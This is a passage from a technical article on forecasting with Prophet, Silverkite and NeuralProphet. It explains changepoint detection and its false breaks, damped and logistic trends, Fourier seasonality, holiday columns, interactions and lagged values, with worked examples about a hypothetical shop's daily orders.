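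The *Changepoint Detection* tutorial in Greykite's documentation shows how much the result depends on such settings. It uses daily views of the Wikipedia page on the American football player Peyton Manning from December 2007 to January 2016. With the default settings, the search finds 23 changepoints, the last in June 2015. With weekly averages, 25 candidates, a stronger yearly pattern and no candidates in the last 20% of the history, it finds 15, the last in November 2013. The final slope is therefore based on less than eight months of data with the default settings and more than two years with the others.

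The tutorial prefers the second result, but the dates in that result are suspiciously regular. The first ten run from March 2008 to January 2011 at intervals of 16 to 18 weeks, which is the spacing of the grid, so the search kept ten consecutive candidates. Interest in a football player is unlikely to have changed course on ten evenly spaced dates. The hinges are more likely fitting a curve or some leftover effect of the playing season.

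### Whether the dates are real

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such doubts. It proves that when the true trend is a smooth curve, such as a quadratic, a standard test for a break in a straight line finds a break with probability approaching 1 as the amount of data grows. Data from a business whose growth slows gradually will therefore yield changepoints on dates when nothing happened.

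The lasso penalty also adds false changepoints. Trend filtering, a method related to Prophet's, allows a slope change at every date and penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of these changes. One change of −1.5 incurs the same penalty as changes of −0.8 and −0.7 on neighbouring dates, so the penalty does not favour a single bend. Researchers call the resulting clusters of false changepoints stair-casing, and *How to monitor and mitigate stair-casing in l1 trend filtering* (2014) offers a technique for removing them.

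The alternative is to charge a fixed price for each changepoint, whatever its size, and search for the best combination of dates:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\big(y(t)-\hat y(t)\big)^2 + \beta \times (\text{number of changepoints})$$

A common penalty per changepoint is $\beta = 2\log n$, which is about 13 for the shop's 700 days. Checking every set of changepoints is infeasible, because each date may or may not be one. When the level of a series jumps, software can fit each segment separately and reuse the results. A continuous trend does not allow this, because each segment has to start at the height where the previous one ended. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty*, solved this by recording, for each date, the lowest penalised error as a function of the trend's height on that date. Their algorithm, CPOP, discards sets of changepoints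 that are not the best at any height, and is still guaranteed to find the optimum.

A simulation study compared CPOP with trend filtering and with a faster heuristic that looks for slope changes in many short stretches of data. In series with 7 large slope changes, trend filtering found 16 on average in the shorter series and 29 in the longest. In this and a similar scenario, CPOP found the right number in over 99% of 600 series, and the heuristic did so in all of them. In a harder scenario, the slope changes were drawn at random, so many were small. More than 40% of trend filtering's changepoints were false in that scenario, yet its estimate of the underlying trend was the most accurate of the three, because shrinkage improves the estimate when most changes are small, though it hurts when they are large.

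That test included neither Prophet nor Silverkite, but Prophet penalises slope changes in the same way as trend filtering, on a coarser grid. Its trend line can therefore be a good estimate even when its changepoint dates are a poor record of events. Silverkite's adaptive weights and spacing rule counteract the clustering, though the evenly spaced Wikipedia dates suggest that they don't remove every false change. Exact search is also slower. CPOP took between tens of seconds and a few minutes per series, while trend filtering took a few seconds.

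Exact search also requires the forecaster to choose the penalty for each break. Abdikhadir combined a near-exact search with sine and cosine columns and an ARMA model of the errors, which carries short-run dependence forward. On quarterly US gross domestic product (GDP) from 2002 to 2025, one of his criteria gave 2 breaks and another gave 6, and he chose 5. Across the 72 monthly series of a 2016 forecasting competition, his model had a mean MASE of 0.820, against 0.841 for exponential smoothing and 1.029 for Prophet with default settings. The competition's organisers had generated 48 of the series artificially, some as straight lines with breaks, and Abdikhadir credits the result mainly to this. The test also does not separate the effect of the search from that of the error model.

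### Extending the last slope

When forecasting, both libraries keep the hinge coefficients fixed, so the trend continues at the slope of its last segment. Prophet can simulate future slope changes to widen the uncertainty interval, but the central trend line stays straight.

How precisely the data determine the last slope depends mainly on the length of the last segment. If the earlier trend is known and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$, a slope change $d$ days before the end of the history has a standard error of

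$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\dots+d^2}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{d^{1.5}}$$

With the shop's noise of 40 orders, the figures are as follows. Day 1,064 is a year after the last observation.

| Changepoint | Standard error of slope change (orders a day) | Effect on day 730 (orders) | Effect on day 1,064 (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 560 | 0.04 | 7 | 21 |
| Day 650 | 0.20 | 16 | 82 |
| Day 670 | 0.43 | 26 | 170 |
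| Day 690 | 2.4 | 95 | 890 |

These errors come from random noise alone, and a real but temporary event causes larger ones. Suppose a promotion raises the shop's orders by 100 a day on days 690 to 696, nobody records it, and the model allows the trend to bend on day 670. Least squares then adds about 1.9 orders a day to the last slope, which raises the forecast by about 115 orders for day 730 and about 750 for day 1,064. An exact search with the usual penalty would also accept the bend, since it lowers the scaled squared error by about 16 and the penalty is only 13.

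The lasso penalty offers some protection because it shrinks late bends much more than early ones. It reduces a slope change by an amount inversely proportional to the column's sum of squares, adjusted for overlap with other columns. A hinge that starts on day 670 has few non-zero entries, so its sum of squares is small. At Prophet's default strength, the penalty reduces the shop's bend on day 400 by less than 0.01 orders a day and a bend on day 670 by more than 1. The larger reduction would remove most of the false slope from the promotion.

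It would also delay the recognition of a real change, and a ban on late changepoints would delay it even more. Suppose a competitor opens on day 650 and the shop's trend turns from growth of 0.5 orders a day to a decline of 2. Prophet's last candidate is around day 559, so the model has to fit a single slope to everything after that date. Even without a penalty, the best-fitting final slope is close to zero. The forecast is then about 120 orders too high for day 730 and about 780 too high for day 1,064. The data were good enough to find this break, since the change of −2.5 in the table is more than ten times its standard error.

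Facebook justifies the 80% limit on the grounds that it leaves enough data to project the trend and keeps the trend from following fluctuations at the end. The shop's example suggests that a fixed share of the history is a crude rule. Banning bends in the last 140 days is far more than needed to guard against noise, and in a ten-year history the same rule would block the last two years. A 30-day ban, as in the bike-rental model, would let the trend bend in response to the competitor. But it would also allow a bend on day 660, where the promotion would tilt the trend by more than 1 order a day.

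US GDP is a real example of this danger. Abdikhadir fitted a trend to log GDP with breaks at the end of 2019 and in the second and fourth quarters of 2020. During the rebound from the COVID-19 lockdowns, the slope was 0.0383 a quarter. Extending that slope from the end of 2020 would have given a forecast of about 17% growth over the following year. The slope of the next segment was 0.0072, or about 3% a year. He advises against models with breaks near the end of the series.

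### Known dates, damped trends and ceilings

The direct remedy is to add known events to the model. An analyst who knows about the competitor can enter day 650 as a changepoint, and one who knows about the promotion can give that week its own zero-or-one column, which keeps its effect out of the trend. Prophet accepts either a list of dates in place of its grid or the grid plus extra dates, and it still applies the penalty to every changepoint. Silverkite adds the analyst's dates to those it has detected. If an analyst's date and a detected date are closer than a chosen distance, Greykite keeps the analyst's date by default.

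A changepoint's date shows only when the slope changed, whereas an outside variable can track how strong an influence was over time. *DemandLens* (2025), a demand-forecasting study built on Prophet, compared changepoints with explicit COVID-19 columns. With the penalty relaxed from 0.05 to 0.5, the changepoints coincided with lockdown announcements, but the columns better captured how demand rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic.

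If nobody knows why the slope changed, the forecaster can choose to trust it less. A damped trend multiplies the last slope by a shortened distance instead of the full one. *CTLite* (2026), a model for irregularly spaced series, uses a convenient formula for this. For a forecast $e$ steps ahead, the distance is

$$h(e) = \frac{1-\exp(-d\,e)}{d}$$

where $d$ is a positive damping coefficient that the model learns. For small $e$ this is close to $e$ itself, and for large $e$ it approaches $1/d$. With $d$ = 0.01, a forecast 31 days ahead extends the slope by about 27 days, and one 365 days ahead by only 97. In a linear model, the forecaster can apply it by adding $h(e)$ instead of $e$ to the day number and to every active hinge in the future rows.

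For the shop, damping cuts the error that the promotion causes in the year-ahead forecast from about 750 orders to about 250. But it also shrinks real growth, so the true slope of 0.5 orders a day would add 49 orders over the year instead of 183. The right value of $d$ depends on how often past slopes lasted, which rolling-origin tests at the intended horizon can measure if the history is long enough.

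The extreme case is a flat trend, which Prophet offers as a setting. Prophet's documentation page *Saving models* compares flat and linear trends on pedestrian counts from one sensor, with counts from a nearby sensor as an outside variable. The linear trend kept rising through the test period, so its forecasts overshot by more and more, while the flat version followed the other sensor and had a much lower MAPE. The nearby counts were known for the whole test period, as they would not be in an ordinary forecast. According to the page, using a flat trend on a series that does grow pushes the growth into the noise and makes the uncertainty interval very wide. Prophet has no damped option, and its maintainers do not plan to develop the model further, so anyone who wants damping has to edit the source code.

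Prophet's remaining option is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

$$g(t) = \frac{C}{1+\exp\!\big(-k(t-b)\big)}$$

$C$ is the ceiling, $k$ the growth rate and $b$ the date on which the trend reaches half the ceiling. Changepoints alter $k$, and again an offset has to move so that the curve does not jump. If the rate changes from $k$ to $k+\delta$ on date $c$, the exponent must have the same value just before and just after, so $(k+\delta)(c-b-\gamma) = k(c-b)$. Solving for the shift gives

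$$\gamma = (c-b)\left(1-\frac{k}{k+\delta}\right)$$

With several changepoints, Prophet applies this correction at each in turn, using the rate and offset in force at that date.

Suppose the shop's market is worth at most 2,500 orders a day and its trend stands at 1,950 on the last day. With the true slope of 0.5 a day, a logistic trend reaches about 2,110 after a year and a straight line about 2,130, so the choice hardly matters. If the model wrongly estimates the slope at 2.4, the straight line reaches about 2,830, well above the market's limit, and the logistic curve about 2,410. The ceiling reduces the error from a slope that is too steep but does not remove it. It helps even less with a false decline, because the curve falls towards zero unless the analyst sets a higher floor.

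The analyst has to supply the ceiling for every date, including future ones. Prophet's *Forecasting Growth* suggests setting it from data or knowledge of the market size, and it can rise over time. Taylor and Letham used the number of people with internet access as an example, and found outside forecasts such as the World Bank's population projections useful. The ceiling is therefore an assumption about the business, which the analyst usually cannot check against the series until growth has slowed.

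### Tests of forecasts after a break

Recent experiments support the idea that one fixed rule cannot handle both of the shop's cases well. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) simulated groups of 600 monthly series, some with lasting shocks at observation 101 of 120 and others with isolated outliers. It compared choosing a new model form on a fixed schedule with waiting for evidence that the old one was failing. Waiting did worse when the level had shifted, but better when the disturbance was an outlier, because the schedule selected new forms from corrupted data. The horizon was only three months, so the experiment measures the harm from reacting late more than the harm from extending a wrong slope for a year.

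*SynForecast* (2026) isolated the effect of a break by forecasting 300 artificial monthly series with and without one. Each series had 144 observations, and the break was a single jump of three times the series' typical standard deviation. Exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history lost little accuracy when the jump came six or more months before the forecast. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but badly affected by recent ones. The experiment did not include a hinge trend. Exponential smoothing can move its level directly, whereas a hinge trend has to bend towards the new level, which it cannot do if late changepoints are banned. Adding a step column at the break avoids the problem when the date is known. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), a guide for business analysts, warns that Prophet may smooth over sudden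 breaks and forecast poorly during and just after them, and recommends methods that detect breaks explicitly.

*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) shows slope errors most clearly, using artificial series with known trends. Its score is 1 when a forecast continues the true slope and 0 when it is flat. Exponential smoothing with an additive trend scored 1.019 on straight-line growth but 1.341 on growth that was levelling off, so it overshot by about a third. Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecasting model, scored 0.796 on straight lines and 0.359 on exponential growth. Its flatter forecasts helped on series with no trend, where it had the lowest error and exponential smoothing projected slopes that did not exist. A hinge trend extended without damping also continues at its last estimated slope, so it has the same weakness as exponential smoothing on growth that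 is levelling off.

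## Seasonality, holidays and interactions

Prophet and Silverkite use sine and cosine columns to model patterns that repeat with a fixed period, and zero-or-one columns to mark holidays and other dated events.

### Fourier terms and their order

A seasonal pattern with period $P$ is a sum of sine and cosine waves:

$$s(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[a_n\sin\frac{2\pi n t}{P} + b_n\cos\frac{2\pi n t}{P}\right]$$

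For daily data, $P$ is 7 for the weekly pattern and 365.25 for the yearly one. Each $n$ up to the order $N$ adds a pair of columns that complete $n$ cycles per period, so the pattern has $2N$ columns and its shortest cycle lasts $P/N$ days. Taylor and Letham typically use order 3 for weekly patterns and order 10 for yearly ones.

Three weekly pairs do the same job on daily data as a separate column for each day of the week. The shop's Saturday column, for example, is exactly

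$$\text{Saturday}(t) = \frac{1}{7}+\frac{2}{7}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\cos\frac{2\pi n(t-2)}{7}$$

because day 2 is a Saturday. On Saturdays all three cosines equal 1 and the sum is 1/7 + 6/7 = 1. On any other day they add up to −1/2, which gives 1/7 − 1/7 = 0. Each shifted cosine is a mixture of the sine and cosine columns in its pair, so least squares produces the same forecast either way. The coefficients are much harder to read, though. The Saturday effect of −150 turns into six coefficients between −42 and 39, none of which stands for Saturday, and an analyst has to add up the waves to see the pattern.

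With only two pairs, the best fit puts Saturdays 107 orders below normal instead of 150, and wrongly puts Fridays and Sundays 39 below. A fourth pair adds nothing, because at whole days its cosine equals the third pair's and its sine is the third pair's with the sign reversed. The documentation for e-dyn's forecasting software therefore limits the number of pairs to half the number of observations per period, rounded down, which is 3 here. LinkedIn's slightly looser rule would allow the redundant fourth pair, which does little harm under a ridge penalty.

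A yearly pattern of order 10 has 20 columns, in 10 sine and cosine pairs. Its shortest wave lasts about 36 days, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a one-day holiday. If daily orders fall by 300 on the same date every year, the closest fit is a dip of about 17 on that date, spread over more than two weeks on each side. Doubling the number of pairs deepens the dip to only about 34. An exact match would take 182 pairs, or nearly one column for every day of the year.

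Raising the Fourier order also makes the model more likely to repeat one-off events in its forecasts. If an unrecorded promotion adds 100 orders a day for one week of a two-year history, a model with ten yearly pairs forecasts about 20 extra orders a day in the same week next year. With 20 pairs, it forecasts about 36. LinkedIn gives typical Fourier orders of up to 15 for yearly patterns, 12 for patterns within the day and 4 for others, and recommends choosing among them by rolling tests.

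### Less than two years of history

By default, Prophet fits a yearly pattern only when the series covers at least two years, and Silverkite's automatic setting follows a similar rule. e-dyn explains that one cycle is for learning the pattern and another for confirming that it is stable. The shop's 700 days are 30 short of two years, so Prophet would leave out the yearly pattern, and any summer lull would end up in the trend or the errors.

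An analyst can force the yearly pattern into the model, but with a single year of data it competes with the trend. Ten pairs of waves can reproduce about 94% of the variation in a straight line over one year. Only the difference in level between the first and last days then separates growth from seasonality, and the standard error of the slope becomes about four times as large. Changepoints make the problem worse because a trend that bends can imitate a season. LinkedIn's *Changepoints* warns that a very flexible trend can become conflated with the yearly pattern in this situation. The mistake would not show in the data until the second year, when growth that the model had fitted as seasonality fails to reverse.

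### Columns for holidays and events

Even a yearly pattern with a wave for every day would miss holidays that move. Thanksgiving in the United States fell on 26 November in 2015 and on 22 November in 2018. Taylor and Letham give each event a column that is 1 on every listed date and 0 otherwise:

$$h(t) = \sum_i \kappa_i\,\mathbf{1}(t\in D_i)$$

$D_i$ is the set of dates for event $i$ and $\kappa_i$ is its effect. Because people also behave differently before and after a holiday, the forecaster can add a column for each neighbouring day. LinkedIn's *Holidays and Events* documents a default of two days on each side, which makes five columns per holiday. Hosseini and colleagues treat the starts and ends of months and quarters the same way, since business series often jump then.

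The list of dates must cover the future as well as the past. Facebook's *Modeling Holidays and Special Events* explains that Prophet estimates the effect of an event with no future dates but leaves it out of the forecast. This suits a one-off event, but if an analyst forgets to enter next year's holiday, the forecast will show no dip on that date. The dates must also match how the series was built. If each value is a seven-day running total, a holiday affects that day and the next six, and LinkedIn's software can mark all seven.

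The main difficulty with holidays is that an annual event occurs only once or twice in the shop's history. With noise of 40 orders, the standard error of its effect is 40 orders after one occurrence and about 28 after two. Ten such holidays with two extra days on each side need 50 columns, each learned from one or two days. LinkedIn advises against modelling every holiday of every country separately and by default puts the minor ones into a shared column. Sharing a column averages out some of the noise but treats the holidays' effects as equal. For two holidays that have each occurred once, it lowers the expected squared error if their true effects differ by less than about 57 orders.

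A penalty offers a compromise between sharing one effect across events and estimating a separate effect for each. Facebook's example uses the Peyton Manning page views. One pair of columns marks each of his playoff games and the day after, and another pair does the same for the Super Bowl. Because the Super Bowl is also a playoff game, its effect is added to the playoff effect. The series holds logarithms of daily views, according to Greykite's documentation, so effects that add in the model multiply the views. A playoff game multiplies views by about 3.4 on the day and 6.7 on the day after. For the Super Bowl, the combined multipliers are 11 and 29.

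The history ends in January 2016 and contains 12 playoff games but only two Super Bowls. When Facebook tightened the prior scale for holidays from 10 to 0.05, the playoff effects shrank by less than 3%, while the Super Bowl effects shrank by 20% on the day and 32% on the day after. The forecast for the Monday after the 2016 Super Bowl fell from 29 to about 17 times the usual level. In effect, the penalty moved the estimate for the Super Bowl closer to that for a playoff game. Facebook does not report which forecast was more accurate.

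Separate columns also become unwieldy when an effect lasts for weeks, as Christmas shopping does. Marthaler (2020), in *Tis the Season...to be Bayesian!*, an article for the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, replaces them with one curve per holiday:

$$h(t) = 2\lambda\,\frac{\exp(-|z|^{\omega})}{1+\exp(-\kappa z)},\qquad z=\frac{t-\mu}{w}$$

Here $t$ counts days from the holiday, $\lambda$ sets the size of the effect, $\mu$ shifts its peak, $w$ sets its width, $\omega$ its sharpness and $\kappa$ its lopsidedness. These five parameters describe a curve of any length, but the curve is not linear in them, so ordinary penalised regression cannot fit it. The model also needs a prior that pushes most effects towards zero. Marthaler found that without one, every holiday became active and the model overfitted.

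Marthaler fitted the model to four years of Google search counts, forecast the fifth, and gave it a list of 13 American holidays. For the term "fireworks", the forecast followed the spikes closely but the explanation was partly wrong, so a good fit does not confirm that the holiday labels are right. The model attributed one spike to Halloween, when the likely cause was Guy Fawkes Day on 5 November, a British event missing from the list. It also split the July spike between Independence Day and Father's Day. For "pumpkin spice", it attributed the effect of a Starbucks drink launch to Labor Day, and the estimated effect stretched back over two months. Overlapping indicator windows would also make it hard to separate the effects of neighbouring events.

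On hourly data, a single indicator lowers all 24 hours of a holiday by the same amount. Silverkite can also change the shape of the day. For an event that starts at $t_i$ and lasts $l$ hours, it adds the columns

$$\sin\frac{2\pi k(t-t_i)}{l},\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi k(t-t_i)}{l},\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

which are zero outside the event. The plain indicator has to stay in the model, because these waves average to zero over the event and cannot change its total. The price is another $2K$ columns learned from a handful of days.

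### Interactions

An interaction is a column made by multiplying two others. If $d(t)$ is a daily sine column and $w(t)$ is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise, the model can contain

$$a\,d(t) + c\,w(t)\,d(t)$$

The model is still linear, but the wave then has a coefficient of $a$ on weekdays and $a+c$ at weekends, so $c$ measures how much the weekend differs.

The shop's forecast for day 730 subtracted 150 orders for a Saturday and 300 for a holiday. If holiday orders are equally low on every day of the week, subtracting the full 450 is too much. The shop could correct this with an interaction, a Saturday-times-holiday column with a coefficient of 150. But with 20 holidays in 700 days, only about three would fall on a Saturday, so the standard error of that coefficient would be at least 23.

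*A flexible forecasting model for production systems* uses two interactions in its bike-rental model. Rentals peak twice a day on weekdays and once a day at weekends, so the LinkedIn team multiplied the daily waves by a weekend indicator. They found the second interaction by looking at the weekly pattern month by month. It was faint when averaged over the year, but April's pattern differed clearly from the rest because of the city's cherry-blossom festival. They therefore multiplied the weekly waves by an indicator for 20 March to 30 April.

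| Pattern | Order | Columns | Finest wave | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 15 | 30 | 24 days | None |
| Weekly | 3 | 6 | 56 hours | Cherry-blossom season |
| Daily | 12 | 24 | 2 hours | Weekend |

The daily Fourier order of 12 is the highest that hourly data can support, because the twelfth sine is zero at every whole hour and the other 23 columns plus a constant can match any 24 hourly values. The weekly waves are much coarser, but they only have to shift the general level from day to day. The model also has separate indicators for common holidays and for the day before and after each.

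Without the weekend interaction, a weekly pattern would need a much higher order to produce the two daily shapes. Giving each of the 168 hours of the week its own level takes 84 sine-cosine pairs. The interaction needs at most 24 extra columns, and it makes explicit the assumption that all weekdays share one shape and both weekend days share another.

In the Manning example in Prophet's documentation, Facebook achieves the same effect by replacing the weekly pattern with two, one for the months of the football season and one for the rest of the year. Only the in-season pattern shows large increases on Sundays and Mondays. Without a penalty, two separate patterns give the same forecast as one pattern plus an interaction. A penalty on separate patterns pulls each one towards a flat week, whereas a penalty on an interaction pulls the exceptional period towards the ordinary one. The interaction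 is therefore safer when the exceptional period is short, like the six weeks of cherry blossom.

LinkedIn offers ready-made interactions, including event with daily pattern and trend with weekend, which lets weekend traffic grow faster than weekday traffic. By default it limits them to five daily and two weekly pairs, and it advises against switching on every set at once. Interactions can add many columns. A separate weekly pattern for each month would need 66 interaction columns on daily data, and each month's pattern would be estimated from only four or five weeks a year.

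### Seasonal changepoints

An interaction can also let a pattern change permanently. Silverkite multiplies each Fourier column by an indicator that is 0 up to a date $t_k$ and 1 afterwards:

$$S_{\text{new}}(t) = S(t) + \sum_{k}\mathbf{1}(t>t_k)\,S_k(t)$$

Every $S_k$ is a complete set of waves with its own coefficients, and after $t_k$ the pattern is the sum of the old set and the new one. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a new recommendation system that changes when an app sends notifications, and therefore when people use the app. Each seasonal pattern can have its own change dates, so the weekly shape may change while the yearly one stays the same.

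Silverkite removes the trend and then finds seasonal changepoints with the adaptive lasso, as it does for trend changepoints. The LinkedIn team considered a group penalty, which keeps or drops all the waves of one pattern at one date together, but preferred to penalise each wave separately because replacing the whole set at once made the pattern change too abruptly. The seasonal pattern can still jump on a changepoint date, unlike the trend, whose hinges always join up.

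In the bike data, the yearly swing between warm and cold months grew until 2017 and then shrank, so a single yearly pattern would be wrong at both ends of the series. Each yearly changepoint adds 30 columns, and a new yearly pattern needs at least a year of data to appear in full, so the team allowed no seasonal changepoints in the last 365 days. The same rule would exclude any useful yearly changepoint for the shop, since a full year of data on each side of the date takes 730 days. A weekly pattern needs only a few weeks on each side.

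### Additive and multiplicative seasonality

Many seasonal effects grow with the business. Suppose a shop's ordinary level is 1,000 orders a day in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 3,000 in its third, and December is 20% above that level each year. An additive model with the correct trend estimates one December effect of 400 orders a day for all three years, the average of 200, 400 and 600.

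| Year | Trend | December orders | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 3,600 |
| 4 (forecast) | 4,000 | | 4,400 | 4,800 |

The additive fit is too high at first and too low later, and its forecast falls short by 400 orders a day if December stays at 20%. Facebook shows the same pattern of errors with monthly numbers of air passengers. Prophet's multiplicative setting fixes it by making the seasonal effect a fraction of the trend:

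$$y(t) = g(t)\,\big(1+s(t)+h(t)\big)+e(t)$$

By default, holiday effects are also fractions of the trend, and the component plot shows them as percentages. The model adds the seasonal and holiday percentages, so in a month with a seasonal effect of 20% and a holiday effect of −20%, the forecast equals the trend.

A linear model can achieve much the same with an interaction between the trend columns and the seasonal ones. In the table, a column equal to the year number in December and 0 otherwise, with a coefficient of 200, fits all three years exactly. Both methods assume that the seasonal effect will keep growing with the trend. Hosseini and colleagues object that multiplicative effects can become too large at long horizons. They prefer seasonal changepoints, which hold the latest pattern at a fixed size. In the example, a changepoint before the third year would give a December effect of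 600 and a forecast of 4,600 for the fourth. That forecast is 200 too low if the December effect keeps growing and exactly right if it has stopped. The changepoint is the more cautious choice when the trend is doubtful, since an error in a multiplicative model's trend also enlarges its seasonal effects.

Fitting the logarithm of the series makes every effect multiplicative, including the trend. A straight line on the log scale is constant percentage growth. Fitted to the logs of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, it forecasts a level of about 5,450 for the fourth year, whereas a straight line on the original scale forecasts 4,000. Even if the log trend bends after the second year and continues at the latest growth rate, the forecast is 4,500. Prophet's multiplicative setting keeps the trend linear on the original scale, so the two methods can estimate the same December effect and still give very different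 forecasts.

Taking the logarithm also means that the plotted components add up to the logarithm of orders, not to orders. The December effect appears as 0.18, and an analyst has to take its exponential to get the factor of 1.2. If each component is converted into orders separately, the results no longer add up to the total. For example, with a trend of 4,000 orders, a December factor of 1.2 and a holiday factor of 0.8, December alone adds 800 orders and the holiday alone removes 800, but together they give 4,000 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 3,840, which is 160 below the trend. There is no single correct way to split those 160 orders between the two effects, and the number of orders the holiday removed depends on which factor is applied first. The holiday effect is therefore better reported as a 20% cut in orders.

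The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method cannot be used for a product with no sales on some days. Also, when errors are symmetric on the log scale, converting the forecast back gives the median, which is lower than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the gap is about 4.5%, enough to matter when a planner sums daily forecasts for a yearly budget. Marthaler's model avoids both problems by treating the series as random counts and taking the logarithm of their mean, but it needs a fitting method other than least squares.

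### Events that change in size

The holiday columns in both libraries assume an event has the same effect each time. Suppose the shop runs an annual sale that brings 300 extra orders in its first year and 600 in its second. With a single indicator, the fitted effect is 450 extra orders, and the forecast for the third sale uses the same number. If the shop's usual orders also doubled between the two sales, a multiplicative effect describes both correctly.

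If the sale grew because the discounts were deeper, a multiplicative effect does not help. The model needs a column for the size of the discount, with a planned value for the coming sale. Multiplying the sale column by the year number would let the model match both past sales perfectly and forecast 900, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, and the history contains no third sale to test it.

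## Lagged values, outside variables and prediction intervals

Trend, seasonal and holiday columns depend only on the date, so they cannot account for a heatwave or a rival's empty shelves lifting the shop's orders for several days. The model's errors on neighbouring days are then similar. *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* reports that the dependence left after fitting these columns is often far smaller than the series itself, but that modelling it still improves forecasts, especially at short horizons.

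### Lags and averages of lags

Let $m(t)$ be the curve that the calendar columns draw and $u(t) = y(t) - m(t)$ the gap between actual orders and the curve. Suppose half of each day's gap carries over to the next, so that $u(t) = 0.5\,u(t-1) + \varepsilon(t)$, where $\varepsilon(t)$ is fresh noise. Replacing each $u$ by $y - m$ gives

$$y(t) = \big[m(t) - 0.5\,m(t-1)\big] + 0.5\,y(t-1) + \varepsilon(t)$$

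The part in square brackets depends only on the date, so calendar columns can still represent it. Yesterday's orders, $y(t-1)$, become one more column, called a lag, and the model stays linear.

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 40 orders, the lag cuts the typical error of a one-day forecast to about 35. The error rises to 39 two days ahead, and by a week ahead the lag no longer helps. The lag helps more when gaps last longer. If 90% of the gap carried over each day, the error would be about 17 orders after one day and 35 after seven.

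The lag also changes the other coefficients. On a Sunday, the lag column contains Saturday's low figure, so the calendar part has to add back 75 orders. The shop's table has a Saturday column but would also need a Sunday one. The trend coefficients halve too, which changes how the trend component looks on a plot.

Some dependence lasts for weeks, and a separate column for each of the last 21 days would add 21 overlapping columns. Silverkite can average several lags into one column instead. For daily data, two useful averages are

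$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} y(t-i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{y(t-7)+y(t-14)+y(t-21)}{3}$$

One average gives the level of the past week, and the other gives the level of the same weekday over three weeks. Averaging limits the effect of unusual days on the forecast. If a holiday cut last Thursday's orders by 300 and the seven-day lag has a coefficient of 0.3, this Thursday's forecast falls by 90, even if this Thursday is an ordinary day. With the three-week average and the same coefficient, it falls by only 30.

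Adding lags removes one advantage of curve-fitting, its tolerance of gaps in the data. A missing day now makes its own row unusable, along with every later row that uses it as a lag, so the forecaster has to fill in the missing value, usually by interpolation.

### Filling in the days between

A forecast for tomorrow can use today's orders. A forecast for the day after tomorrow needs tomorrow's orders, which do not exist yet, so the model has to use its own forecast in their place. Suppose the shop records 2,029.5 orders on day 699, which is 80 above the curve. With the lag coefficient of 0.5, the next three days work out as follows:

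| Day | Calendar part | Orders on the day before | Forecast | Above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 975.25 | 2,029.5 (recorded) | 1,990 | 40 |
| 701 | 975.5 | 1,990 (forecast) | 1,970.5 | 20 |
| 702 (Saturday) | 825.75 | 1,970.5 (forecast) | 1,811 | 10 |

The correction halves each day, so the forecast returns to the curve. If the fitted lag coefficient were 1.1 instead, the excess of 80 would grow to 88, then 97, then 106, and reach about 1,400 by the thirtieth day. With several lags and positive coefficients, the forecast diverges whenever the coefficients add up to more than 1.

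Hosseini and colleagues recommend regularisation partly because it lowers this risk, but a ridge penalty does little to lower it for lag columns unless the forecaster rescales them first.

The alternative is to use only lags at least as long as the horizon, because the shop has always observed those values when it forecasts. For a three-day forecast, the shortest permitted lag is three days. The model never uses its own forecasts as inputs, so they cannot diverge within the horizon. But the forecast for day 700 then uses the orders of day 697 and ignores the surge on day 699. Only an eighth of a gap remains by the third day, so at this level of persistence the long lag adds little.

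LinkedIn's *Auto-regression*, a page of the Greykite documentation, describes an automatic setting that uses long lags for horizons of up to 30 days. If a user asks for shorter lags, Silverkite simulates many possible futures and fills in the missing days in each. The page suggests 10 to 50 simulations while tuning and 200 to 250 in production. Because the model is linear, the average of many simulated futures is close to the plain recursion in the table, so the simulations are mainly useful for showing how much the futures vary.

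### The bike-rental test

*A flexible forecasting model for production systems* tests lags on its hourly bike-rental data by comparing 24-hour forecasts made with and without autoregression. The forecasts start from 20 dates near the end of the series, two weeks apart. They are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, which weights large misses more heavily than MAE does.

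Adding lags cut the RMSE from 123.0 to 102.3 rentals an hour, or about 17%. The lags took only six columns: the values 24, 25 and 26 hours earlier, the average for the same hour in the past three weeks, the average of the last seven days of observed data, and the average of the seven days before those. All of them use data at least 24 hours old, so the forecasts needed no simulation. These were the software's default lags for this horizon, and the team did not tune them for the bike data.

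The result covers one series and 20 test days. If the two-week spacing is measured from the start of one test day to the start of the next, all 20 fall on the same weekday. The same team chose the 25-day spacing in its comparison with Prophet and ARIMA to avoid this problem. The benefit also applies only to a one-day horizon, because a two-week forecast would have to omit the three most recent lags or fill them in.

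### Autoregression in NeuralProphet

Taylor and Letham noted that Prophet could include ARIMA-type errors with few changes when the data are evenly spaced, but the released design left them out. Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021) added autoregression in *NeuralProphet*, which keeps Prophet's trend, Fourier terms and events but is built on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. They report much better short-term accuracy than Prophet's.

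Their autoregression module takes the last $p$ values of the series and produces corrections for all $h$ days of the forecast at once. In its default form it is a table of weights with one row per forecast day and one column per lag:

$$\begin{pmatrix}A(t)\\ \vdots\\ A(t+h-1)\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}y(t-1)\\ \vdots\\ y(t-p)\end{pmatrix}$$

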